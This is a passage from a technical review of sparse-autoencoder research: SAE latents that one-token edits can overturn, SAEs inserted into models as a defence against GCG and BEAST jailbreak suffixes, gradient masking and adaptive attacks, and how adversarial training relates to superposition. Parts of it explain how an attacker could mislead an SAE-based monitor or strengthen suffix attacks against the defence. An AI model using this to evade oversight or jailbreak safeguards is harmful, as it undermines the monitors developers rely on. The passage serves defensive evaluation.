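The argument of Li and colleagues also depends on an edit of one token being a small change in meaning. They state this as an assumption. If d_x is the number of tokens that differ between two texts and d_c is the distance between their true concepts, then

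$$L_1\, d_x \le d_c \le L_2\, d_x$$

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The assumption is easy to strain in both directions. Adding "not" to a film review reverses its verdict with one token, while a paraphrase can replace most of the words and leave the meaning almost the same. To allow for both cases, L₂ would have to be large and L₁ very small, and a one-token limit would then say little about meaning.

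Some of the successful edits change what a text is about. For example, "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", with a sports headline as the target. Other edits insert programming terms into ordinary sentences. A good list of concepts should include code after such an edit, but it should also keep the original topic. The adjective and synonym tests are better evidence here because they change the meaning much less.

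Reading the SAE at a single position may exaggerate the problem for a monitor. Each position in these models depends only on itself and earlier positions, so appending a token doesn't change the concept list at any original token, and a monitor that read all positions would still have those lists. Replacing a token can affect every later position, but no earlier ones.

In other tests, which did not depend on the added instruction, Li and colleagues attacked two well-labelled latents from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, at the words where they normally fire. One responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" ten words before "hurled" stopped it from firing there. These examples show that the weakness can appear at ordinary words too, but two latents are too few to show how common it is.

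A latent that disappears at one point may have been active elsewhere. In the smallest model that Bolik and colleagues tested, up to about 60 percent of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had scores near zero at the point of loss, and few were strongly negative, so the concept had faded there rather than being actively suppressed. A monitor that combined several layers might recover some of these latents.

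### From fragile lists to unreliable monitors

Li and colleagues expect the same weakness in transcoders, which approximate the computation of a model component, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models. They infer this because both are also trained without a robustness objective, but they did not test either one.

The paper's first version says SAE concept representations may be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight, and the later version more cautiously adds the condition "without further denoising or postprocessing". The evidence supports the later wording for a monitor that relies on individual latents at one position. Other uses need separate tests. For example, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that passing a model's activations through an SAE makes harmful suffixes harder to find.

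Better training can remove some of the instability. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above those that tend to displace them after a paraphrase. This raised the stability of rare latents by 8.8 points on new texts, with little loss in reconstruction. However, the gain was measured on paraphrases, and an attacker would search for tokens that work against the retrained SAE.

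## Sparse autoencoders inserted as a jailbreak defence

A developer can use an SAE to monitor a model without changing it, or insert the SAE into the model so that later layers receive only its reconstruction of the activations. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested insertion as a defence against jailbreaks and found that optimised suffixes succeeded much less often. They also varied the SAE's layer and sparsity, but in those comparisons they attacked the defended model with suffixes optimised on the undefended one.

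### A reconstruction in place of the activation

The SAE takes in the residual-stream vector h at the chosen layer ℓ, and the next layer receives the reconstruction ĥ instead of h, so all later layers lose anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model's weights stay the same, and the SAEs are public ones that other groups had already trained.

Suppose the vector is (4, 1), and the SAE has one latent for each coordinate and keeps only the stronger latent. The next layer then receives (4, 0). A suffix that changes the vector to (4, 3) has no effect on the rest of the model, because the reconstruction is still (4, 0). If the suffix changes the vector to (4, 5), the second latent is stronger and the next layer receives (0, 5). Real SAEs keep dozens of latents or more, but they can also block small changes, and their output can also jump when a different set of latents is kept.

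### Six models and two suffix attacks

The attacks were GCG and BEAST, and the test set was 218 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. BEAST (Sadasivan et al., 2024) uses no gradients. It builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the most promising partial suffixes at each step.

Across six models, inserting an SAE lowered the median attack success rate (ASR) from 55.0 to 19.05 percent under GCG and from 19.35 to 9.7 percent under BEAST. In the complete GCG results, the medians are nearly the same, 53.2 and 20.0 percent, when the attacker optimises each suffix for the model under attack. In the table, "transferred" suffixes come from a search on the undefended model, and "direct" suffixes come from a search on the model with the SAE.

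| Model (SAE layer) | No suffix, no SAE (%) | No suffix, SAE (%) | GCG, no SAE (%) | Transferred GCG, SAE (%) | Direct GCG, SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (12) | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B (19) | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B (34) | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (19) | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (50) | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
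| Mistral 7B (16) | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

An attacker does not have to use direct suffixes. On Llama 3.1 8B with the SAE, the plain request works more often than either kind of suffix. If the attacker uses the best of these three options for each defended model, the median ASR is 25.0 percent instead of 20.0. That is still less than half the undefended figure, and the ASR falls on all six models, by roughly 45 to 70 percent.

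The BEAST results add little to this, because resisting such a weak attack is not much evidence that a defence works. Among the undefended models, adding a BEAST suffix to the plain request raised the ASR only on Llama 3.3 70B, from 21.6 to 22.5 percent. On Gemma 2 27B, it lowered the ASR from 52.8 to 31.2 percent.

### Sparsity and depth, counted in prompts

With about 218 prompts, a success rate of 0.5 percent means one success. The next table gives the sparsity results with approximate counts. The Gemma SAEs are at layer 20 and have 16,000 latents, and the Llama SAEs are at layer 19 and have 131,000. "Reverse transfer" is how often suffixes made for the defended model succeed on the undefended one.

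| Model | Active latents | Transferred ASR (%) | Successes | Reverse transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.9 | 2 | 26.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 3.2 | 7 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68 | 14.4 | 31 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 138 | 15.6 | 34 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 310 | 21.2 | 46 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 0.5 | 1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 2.3 | 5 | 43.1 |
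| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 2.3 | 5 | 48.2 |

Saiyed and colleagues call this a monotonic dose–response relationship, in which a sparser SAE protects better. The Gemma counts support the broad trend. The rise from 7 successes to 31 is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller steps after it are less certain.

The Llama counts are too low to show a trend. If the one prompt that succeeded at 32 active latents is also among the five that succeeded at 256, only four prompts distinguish the two SAEs. Even if the SAEs were equally vulnerable, all four prompts would succeed against the same one by chance one time in eight.

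Reverse transfer rises steadily on Llama, from about 76 prompts to 105, but on Gemma it first falls. Either way, it measures the danger to a model without an SAE.

For the layer comparison, the researchers moved the SAE through the network.

| Model | Layer | Transferred ASR (%) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 13.9 | 30 |
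| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 8.1 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 51.4 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 7.3 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 6.0 | 13 |

Inserting the autoencoder at a late layer protects less on both models, and the counts are large enough to detect the difference. But the ASR doesn't rise steadily with depth. On Gemma, successful attacks drop from 30 at layer 20 to 18 at layer 30, then jump to 112 at layer 35. On Llama, the ASRs at the first five layers tested are indistinguishable.

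A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, also had its best result at layer 7, where no transferred suffix worked. But its ASR was 31.6 percent at layer 3, so the earliest layer is not always a safe choice.

The size of the depth effect varies widely between models. Layer 35 of Gemma, layer 27 of Llama and layer 23 of Qwen are all a little over four fifths of the way through their networks. Inserting an SAE at these layers left Gemma with about two thirds of its undefended attack success rate, Llama with about an eighth and Qwen with all of it. Each layer also has its own SAE, so depth may not be the only cause.

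These figures don't show which layer or sparsity is best against an attacker who knows about the SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded in 9.2 percent of cases and direct suffixes in 38.1 percent. A setting that stops nearly all transferred suffixes might do much worse against direct ones, as several defences did when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. An attacker could easily prepare direct suffixes for the models in the study, because their weights and SAEs are free to download.

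### Longer searches and a second Llama autoencoder

Saiyed and colleagues tested whether more optimisation would defeat the SAE by running GCG for 500 and for 1,500 steps on 50 prompts. When suffixes made for the undefended model were used on the defended one, successes fell from 5 at 500 steps to 2 at 1,500 on Gemma 2 9B and stayed at 17 on Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that longer optimisation alone does not easily get past the SAE.

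The extra steps only fitted the suffixes more closely to a model without an SAE, so this conclusion needs a different test. That test would optimise the suffixes against the defended model for all 1,500 steps and then measure their success on that model.

The paper says that suffixes made for the defended model improved substantially with more search steps, but its figures come from using those suffixes on the undefended model. Successes rose from 16 to 19 of 50 prompts on Gemma and from 12 to 32 on Llama. The gain of three on Gemma is too small to interpret, but the gain of 20 on Llama suggests that the search there was far from finished after 500 steps. The direct ASR of 14.2 percent in the main results may therefore be too low.

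The 17 successes on Llama, out of 50 prompts (34 percent), also look inconsistent with the sparsity table. In that table, transferred suffixes succeeded in 0.5 to 2.3 percent of cases, which is at most five of 218 prompts, and the 50 prompts are a subset of those 218.

A different SAE probably explains the discrepancy. According to the project's code repository, the main Llama runs use an SAE from the company Goodfire with 65,000 latents, while the layer and sparsity comparisons use another public series with 131,000. The 50-prompt test is more consistent with the Goodfire SAE, because its reverse transfer after 500 steps was 24 percent, close to the 26.1 percent in the main runs and well below the 35 to 48 percent in the sparsity table. The 34 percent is still higher than the main runs' 22.5 percent, perhaps because the sample is small.

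One SAE at layer 19 let through about 49 of about 218 transferred suffixes, while another at the same layer of the same model let through about 1. This difference is much larger than any in the Llama sparsity table. The two SAEs differ in width, training and activation function, and the study does not separate their effects. A developer who chose an SAE only by its layer and number of active latents could get a far weaker defence than the table suggests.

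### Gradient masking

Part of the SAE's success may be due to gradient masking, which hid the weaknesses of Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier by making gradients useless for finding them. Gradients can be missing or wrong, depend on random choices in the defence, or be too small or too large to use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine image defences they examined from one conference relied on this effect. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

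Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain their results because the attacker had full access to gradients through the SAE. But an available gradient can still be uninformative. Athalye and colleagues point out that even when operations are differentiable, following the gradient may not lead to a high loss overall. In the example with the vector (4, 1), the gradient with respect to the second number is zero, even though the reconstruction changes completely once that number passes 4.

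*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed defending image classifiers with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, as a TopK SAE does with its latents. Networks with this function outperformed ordinary ones in all of the paper's white-box tests.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They explain that small input changes drastically alter which values survive, so the network's predictions jump and its gradients stop being useful. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the white-box attack used 400 gradient steps and an averaging technique to estimate the gradient better.

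The parallel is imperfect because that defence changes many layers and the network trains with it, while the SAE is inserted at one layer of a model that has already been trained. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which also jumps at a threshold, but the main Llama runs use ordinary ReLU, which has no jump.

The clearest warning sign is that black-box attacks succeeded more often than white-box ones on the Llama models, which should not happen if the white-box search works properly. Athalye and colleagues list this among several such signs. On Llama 3.1 8B with the SAE, transferred suffixes succeeded in 22.5 percent of cases and direct ones in 14.2 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 18.1 and 5.5 percent. Plain requests also succeeded more often than direct suffixes on both models. On the three Gemma models and Mistral, direct suffixes succeeded more often than transferred ones, so the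 gradients there were of some use.

Besides masking, the attack's loss could explain the Llama results. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement, but the model may produce that phrase and then write nothing harmful. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations use a loss that is a poor proxy for success. Under either explanation, the direct rates on Llama underestimate what an attacker can achieve.

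A lack of warning signs would not rule out gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the usual five signs fail to reveal it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which seems the better way to think about an SAE's effect on gradients. GCG uses gradients only to shortlist tokens, so poor gradients would make it less efficient but would not stop it.

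More steps should help an attack if the gradients are sound, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes, so the longer search on the defended model would be informative here too. Athalye and colleagues also developed an attack that suits an SAE particularly well. For a component that returns approximately its own input, the attacker runs the component normally but treats it as the identity when computing gradients:

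$$\frac{\partial \hat{h}_\ell}{\partial h_\ell} \approx I$$

An SAE is trained to make ĥ close to h, so the approximation is natural. Each step would take about as much compute as before. If suffixes found this way succeeded much more often than the direct ones in the table, masking would account for part of the defence.

### The bottleneck explanation

Saiyed and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call a representational bottleneck. They argue that because all information at one layer has to pass through a limited set of latents, the search has fewer useful directions for changing the model's behaviour.

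In 218 pairs of GCG runs on Llama 3.1 8B, adding the SAE lowered the gradient's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the gradient, from 1.88 to 1.72. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE halved the attack success rate, but the effective rank barely changed, from 1.85 to 1.84. The defence can therefore work without a loss of gradient directions.

The cosine similarity between successive gradients also rose, from 0.50 to 0.80 on Llama and from 0.53 to 0.76 on Gemma. The final loss was 31 percent higher on Llama and 62 percent higher on Gemma. The search clearly made less progress, but masked gradients could also have slowed it.

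The researchers also compared which latents different suffixes activate, using the Jaccard index, the number of latents two texts share divided by the number active in either. Adversarial suffixes scored 0.36 with one another and 0.09 with random text. They infer that attacks converge on a common set of latents, which would explain why suffixes transfer between models and why an SAE disrupts them. But random texts scored 0.33 with one another, so most of the fourfold difference comes from comparing two different kinds of text. Adversarial suffixes were clearly more alike than random texts only on Llama, and were no more alike on Gemma and Mistral.

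The results for transferred suffixes may have a simpler explanation. GCG fits a suffix so closely to one model that almost any disturbance to the activations might break it. The paper cites Smoothed Embeddings, a defence that adds random noise and reportedly reduced GCG's ASR on the model Vicuna from 94 percent to zero. An SAE also disturbs the activations through its reconstruction error, which is usually larger in a sparser SAE. The Gemma sparsity results therefore fit this explanation as well as they fit a bottleneck.

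It is also uncertain whether the defence depends on the concepts the SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features in a synthetic test, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. A useful control would remove the SAE and add random noise of the same size as its reconstruction error to the activations. If transferred suffixes failed just as often, the learned concepts would contribute little to the defence.

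Noise of this kind explains the direct results less well, because the SAE makes the same error every time it processes the same text, so a search can adapt to it. The fall from 77.3 to 38.1 percent on Gemma 2 9B probably has another cause, such as a real bottleneck, masked gradients, or a model that has become worse at answering.

### Plain requests and other evaluators

Inserting the SAE also changed the ASR on plain harmful requests without a suffix. The rate fell in five cases, most sharply from 29.6 to 1.8 percent on Gemma 2 9B, but rose from 18.8 to 26.1 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

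Saiyed and colleagues use the same measure to judge side effects in their layer comparison. It was 12.2 percent with the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma and 23.9 percent with it at layer 27 of Llama. They consider these results degraded behaviour and recommend intermediate layers. But on this measure, the Goodfire SAE in their main Llama runs does slightly worse than the SAE at layer 27, even though it sits at layer 19, an intermediate layer.

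How often a model complies with harmful requests does not reliably predict how well it handles harmless ones. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying latents linked to refusal made a model more robust to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs. The size of this loss depends on the method. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a defence that shifts only the latents that differ when the same harmful request appears with and without a jailbreak. On four models and thirteen attacks, it balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that work on the activations directly. Both methods change selected latents, while insertion discards everything the SAE cannot reconstruct, so neither result shows how much insertion would reduce performance on harmless requests.

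The defence was much less effective against ready-made jailbreak prompts, a different attack family. Its measured effect also depended on how the replies were judged. Adding the SAE changed the mean ASR from 96.0 to 96.9 percent under a check for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help", from 44.8 to 41.4 percent under WildGuard, a safety classifier, and from 23.2 to 16.0 percent under the HarmBench classifier.

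Even the HarmBench difference is uncertain, since the 95 percent intervals overlap (16.5 to 30.0 and 9.2 to 22.7). If the difference is real, it probably did not come from more refusals, because the phrase check found no increase. The replies may have become less harmful or just less coherent. The large reduction for GCG suffixes has therefore not clearly carried over to prompts that need no search.

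### Unstable latents and failed jailbreaks

Li and colleagues found that one token can replace most of the concepts an SAE detects, including on Gemma 2 9B, where Saiyed and colleagues found that the inserted SAE halved GCG's success. These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues measured the latents, while Saiyed and colleagues measured the text the model wrote after receiving the reconstruction.

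An attacker may only need to switch off the latents a monitor uses to mislead it, but a jailbreak requires a reconstruction that causes the later layers to produce a harmful answer. In the two-number example, moving the vector from (4, 1) to (4, 5) replaces the only active latent, which could mislead a monitor. However, the resulting reconstruction, (0, 5), might not produce the reply the attacker wants.

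The instability might contribute to the defence. If small edits change which latents are active, the loss changes abruptly and gradients become less useful for finding an attack, as with the image classifiers that kept only their k largest values. The defence would then be weaker against an attack that treats the SAE as the identity when computing gradients. Neither study tested this connection. An SAE that blocks suffixes may still be an unreliable monitor, so a developer using it for both purposes needs to attack its latents and the model's replies separately.

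## Adversarial training and a model's internal structure

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, unlike inserting an SAE. Researchers have often found that image classifiers trained this way look easier to interpret. If robust models really are simpler inside, the same training could make a model both more robust and easier to study. Results so far vary with the layer, the measure of simplicity and the attack used in training.

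### How overlapping features could help an attacker

The proposed link between robustness and simplicity is superposition, in which a layer has too few dimensions to give every feature a perpendicular direction. Suppose feature i has activation a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, and the layer's vector h is the sum of all the a_i v_i. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of feature j as

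$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because they activate few features at once. An attacker can make it large by shifting many features slightly, choosing the sign of each shift so that the contributions add up.

For example, suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. Shifting one of them by 0.05 changes the readout of feature j by only 0.005, which a model can suppress with a learned threshold, but shifting all 50 by that amount changes it by 0.25.

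How much this helps depends on the threat model. Under an L∞ limit of ε on the features, an attacker can change the readout by up to ε(1 + 50 × 0.1) = 6ε. Under an L2 limit of ε, the maximum change is ε√(1 + 50 × 0.01), or about 1.22ε. Without overlap, the maximum is ε in both cases.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the first test of this idea, in very small networks that compress and then reconstruct a list of features. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a stronger L2 attack. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero, because networks pack in more features when few are active at once. Models with more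 superposition were again more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction, whether adversarial training changes superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and average interference in the robust models was about half that in the ordinary ones. But the robust models often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

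Stevinson and colleagues used the feature directions of a small linear classifier to derive the best perturbation against it, then compared this with the perturbation PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with zero for random perturbations. Attacks transferred between models 5 percent of the time when the models' features were arranged differently and 98 percent of the time when the arrangements had converged. Vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier also showed the predicted structure.

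Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, but not necessary, to create them. If they are right, a model could become robust without losing any superposition, so researchers have to measure the effect of adversarial training on real networks.

### Why robust toy models drop features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposed a mechanism for the toy result. The study used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, with an L2 attack 10 percent as long as the average input. Adversarially trained models left out more features than ordinary models did, shrinking those features' direction vectors almost to zero. This left more room for the remaining features.

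Elimadi tested which features disappear by multiplying 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features stand for what Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features in 2019, meaning patterns that help prediction on clean data but that a small perturbation destroys. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

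The sizes of the features and the attack make the exact match less surprising. At a sparsity of 0.90, an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, while the attack's length is about 0.9 if it follows the same 10 percent rule. The attacker can therefore erase or fake several weak features at once, and the model gains little by representing them. An active strong feature has a value of about 5.7, so the same attack changes it by at most a sixth. The experiment shows that a network drops features the attack can overwhelm, but real features may not divide as clearly into weak and strong.

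The effect also has a limited range. Elimadi tested sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, and excluded values of 0.70 and below, where both kinds of model drop most features, and 0.98 and above, where both keep all of them. The four tested values come from the range where the robust model consistently drops more features, which partly explains why their results agree. The study did not test other threat models, such as L∞, under which overlap helps the attacker much more.

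### Fewer features in some image networks, more in others

Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used SAE reconstruction error as a proxy. They reasoned that an SAE of fixed size reconstructs a layer less accurately when the layer holds more overlapping features. They trained SAEs on ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 attacks of several sizes. At each number of active latents (8, 16 and 32), the SAEs had lower error on more robust models.

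They could think of no other explanation, but a robust model's activations might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct even with the same number of features. Those features would then share fewer effective dimensions, which would mean more superposition. The description of the set-up also contains an error, since the layer sizes it gives, up to 2,048 dimensions, are those of the larger ResNet-50.

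Gorton and Lewis also counted how many latents attacked images activate. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack.

| Place in ResNet-18 | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly triples the count at the last stage, while FGSM hardly changes it. Gorton and Lewis infer that repeated steps exploit interference that builds up through the layers. The stronger attack might instead move the activations further from those the SAE was trained on. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a comparison with random changes of the same size.

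Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features differently and found that adversarial training can raise it. They take each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs and compute the effective number of features F and the superposition ψ of a layer with N neurons:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

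Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second.

PGD training raised the feature count F to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even on ten-class tasks. On three-class tasks, training with weak attacks raised the count, while training with strong ones lowered it below its original value.

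Adversarial training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 removed up to half of the effective features in ResNet-18's early layers, but increased the number in its deepest layers to as much as four times the original. Two researchers who each examined a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deepest layers disappeared.

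They explain the pattern by how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to prune features. Some results don't fit this explanation, as some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The evidence for the width effect in ResNet-18 also comes from only four widths.

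This account could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet's thousand classes put much more pressure on a ResNet-18 than ten classes do. But the two groups also used different measures, which can give conflicting results for the same network. For example, a layer may spread its activity over more latents and still be easy to reconstruct. Neither group reports both measures for the same robust and standard networks, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

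### Similarity between layers

Before anyone trained SAEs on robust models, researchers compared entire layers, usually with centered kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold two layers' activations on the same images, with each column's mean subtracted, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

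Large image networks often contain a block of neighbouring layers that closely resemble one another. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) links this structure to a single direction of variation that dominates all the layers in the block. Another group reported in 2022 that robust networks mostly lack such blocks and that even distant layers in these networks are similar, which might suggest that their layers do less distinct work.

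That group tested the finding in an unusually wide range of settings. It held for ResNet-18 under two other similarity measures (SVCCA and orthogonal Procrustes), on two subsets of ImageNet, and with TRADES in place of standard adversarial training. Seven networks from a public robustness leaderboard, with different designs and training data, also lacked the strong blocks. Networks trained only to resist ordinary corruptions such as bad weather looked much more like standard networks, so the strength of the training attack matters.

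In a related test, the researchers compared a robust network's activations on clean and attacked images. The activations matched closely for L2, JPEG and Gabor attacks but not for simulated snow. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports a similar match for networks trained with several learning schemes.

A different measure of similarity can reverse the main finding. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses a version of CKA that captures small-scale structure, such as how a layer responds to slightly altered copies of an image. By this measure, the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 differ more from one another than those of a standard one. Both results can be true, because two layers may group images in the same way but respond differently to small changes in a single image.

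*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) shows that CKA also gives uniformly high scores to networks trained in similar ways, even when they differ in which changes to the input they ignore. The results of such comparisons depend substantially on the choice of measure, according to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). High similarity between layers is therefore weak evidence that a network is simple.

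*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares robust versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, with the standard model to find where training changed it. The first block of the robust versions resembled no layer of the standard model, and the standard model's first block was most like blocks three to six of the robust ones. Replacing the standard model's components with robust ones, up to the attention part of the first block, gave it nearly all of the robustness. If language models follow the same pattern, a study of one late layer would miss the place where adversarial training matters most.

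### One block of GPT-2

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) compared one normally trained language model with six adversarially trained ones. All seven started from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks and 124 million parameters, and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

The training attack changed the vector that represents each token at the model's input. It took ten PGD steps and could move each vector by an L2 distance of up to 5, 7.5 or 10 percent of the average vector length. The attacked text counted for 20 or 50 percent of the training loss. This kind of attack can produce vectors that match no real token, so a model that resists it may still be vulnerable to changed words or optimised suffixes.

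The main comparison is between the standard model and the most robust one. An attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.642 and the most robust model's by 0.362. To check for gradient masking, Elimadi also required that a ten-step attack do little more damage than a one-step attack. Two of the robust models failed this check. The standard model also failed, but the check was meant only for robust models. All seven models completed the main test task at least 99.4 percent of the time.

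Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 latents, 32 of them active on average, on the residual stream entering block 8. Over three SAE seeds, the mean squared reconstruction error was 1.1293 for the robust model and 1.1601 for the standard one, a reduction of 2.65 percent. The two models' ranges across seeds did not overlap. Comparing errors does not require matching latents between SAEs. With all activation vectors rescaled to the same length, the SAE's loss was still 12 percent lower for the robust model, so the gap does not come from shorter vectors in that model.

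The robust model also had fewer latents active on the test task (1,196 versus 1,612). Across all seven models, the two measures do not always change together. The errors in this table differ slightly from those above because the SAEs used a fixed activation threshold.

| Attack size (%) | Weight of attacked text (%) | Rise in loss under attack | SAE error | Latents active on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
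| None | 0 | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 |

The number of active latents falls steadily as robustness increases. SAE error is lower in every robust model than in the standard one, but among the robust models it does not consistently fall as robustness increases. At each attack size, giving the attacked text more weight made the model more robust but also raised the SAE's error. Two equally robust models have SAE errors of 1.1242 and 1.1432, a difference about 70 percent as large as that between the standard model and the most robust one, although Elimadi calls the irregularities small.

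A third measure does not use an SAE. Elimadi sorted the variances of the activations along their main directions and measured how quickly they decline. The decline became steadily steeper as robustness increased, meaning that variance was concentrated in fewer directions. The SAE therefore cannot be the only source of the apparent simplicity. But the result also supports the other explanation for low SAE error, that the activations become easier to compress without the features overlapping less.

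### Circuits and faithfulness thresholds

A layer can be easy to describe even if the computation that uses it is complicated, so Elimadi also measured circuits. A model can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit is a subset of these edges that is sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. GPT-2 Small's graph has 32,491 edges.

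The behaviour was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score Y is how much the model favours the right name over the wrong one. Elimadi ranked the edges by their estimated effect on Y, kept the top k at their normal values and gave the rest the values they take when the names in the prompt are swapped. The faithfulness of this partial model is

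$$F(k) = \frac{Y_k - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{normal}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

Suppose Y is 4 on the normal prompt, −4 on the swapped one and 2.8 with only the top k edges. Then F is 6.8/8, or 85 percent. A faithfulness threshold is the minimum F a researcher requires before accepting the subset as a circuit, and the circuit's size is the number of edges needed to reach that threshold.

| Edges kept | Standard model, F (%) | Robust model, F (%) |
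|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 20 |
| 512 | 73 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 91 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 97 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 92 |
| 8,000 | 91 | 98 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 99 |

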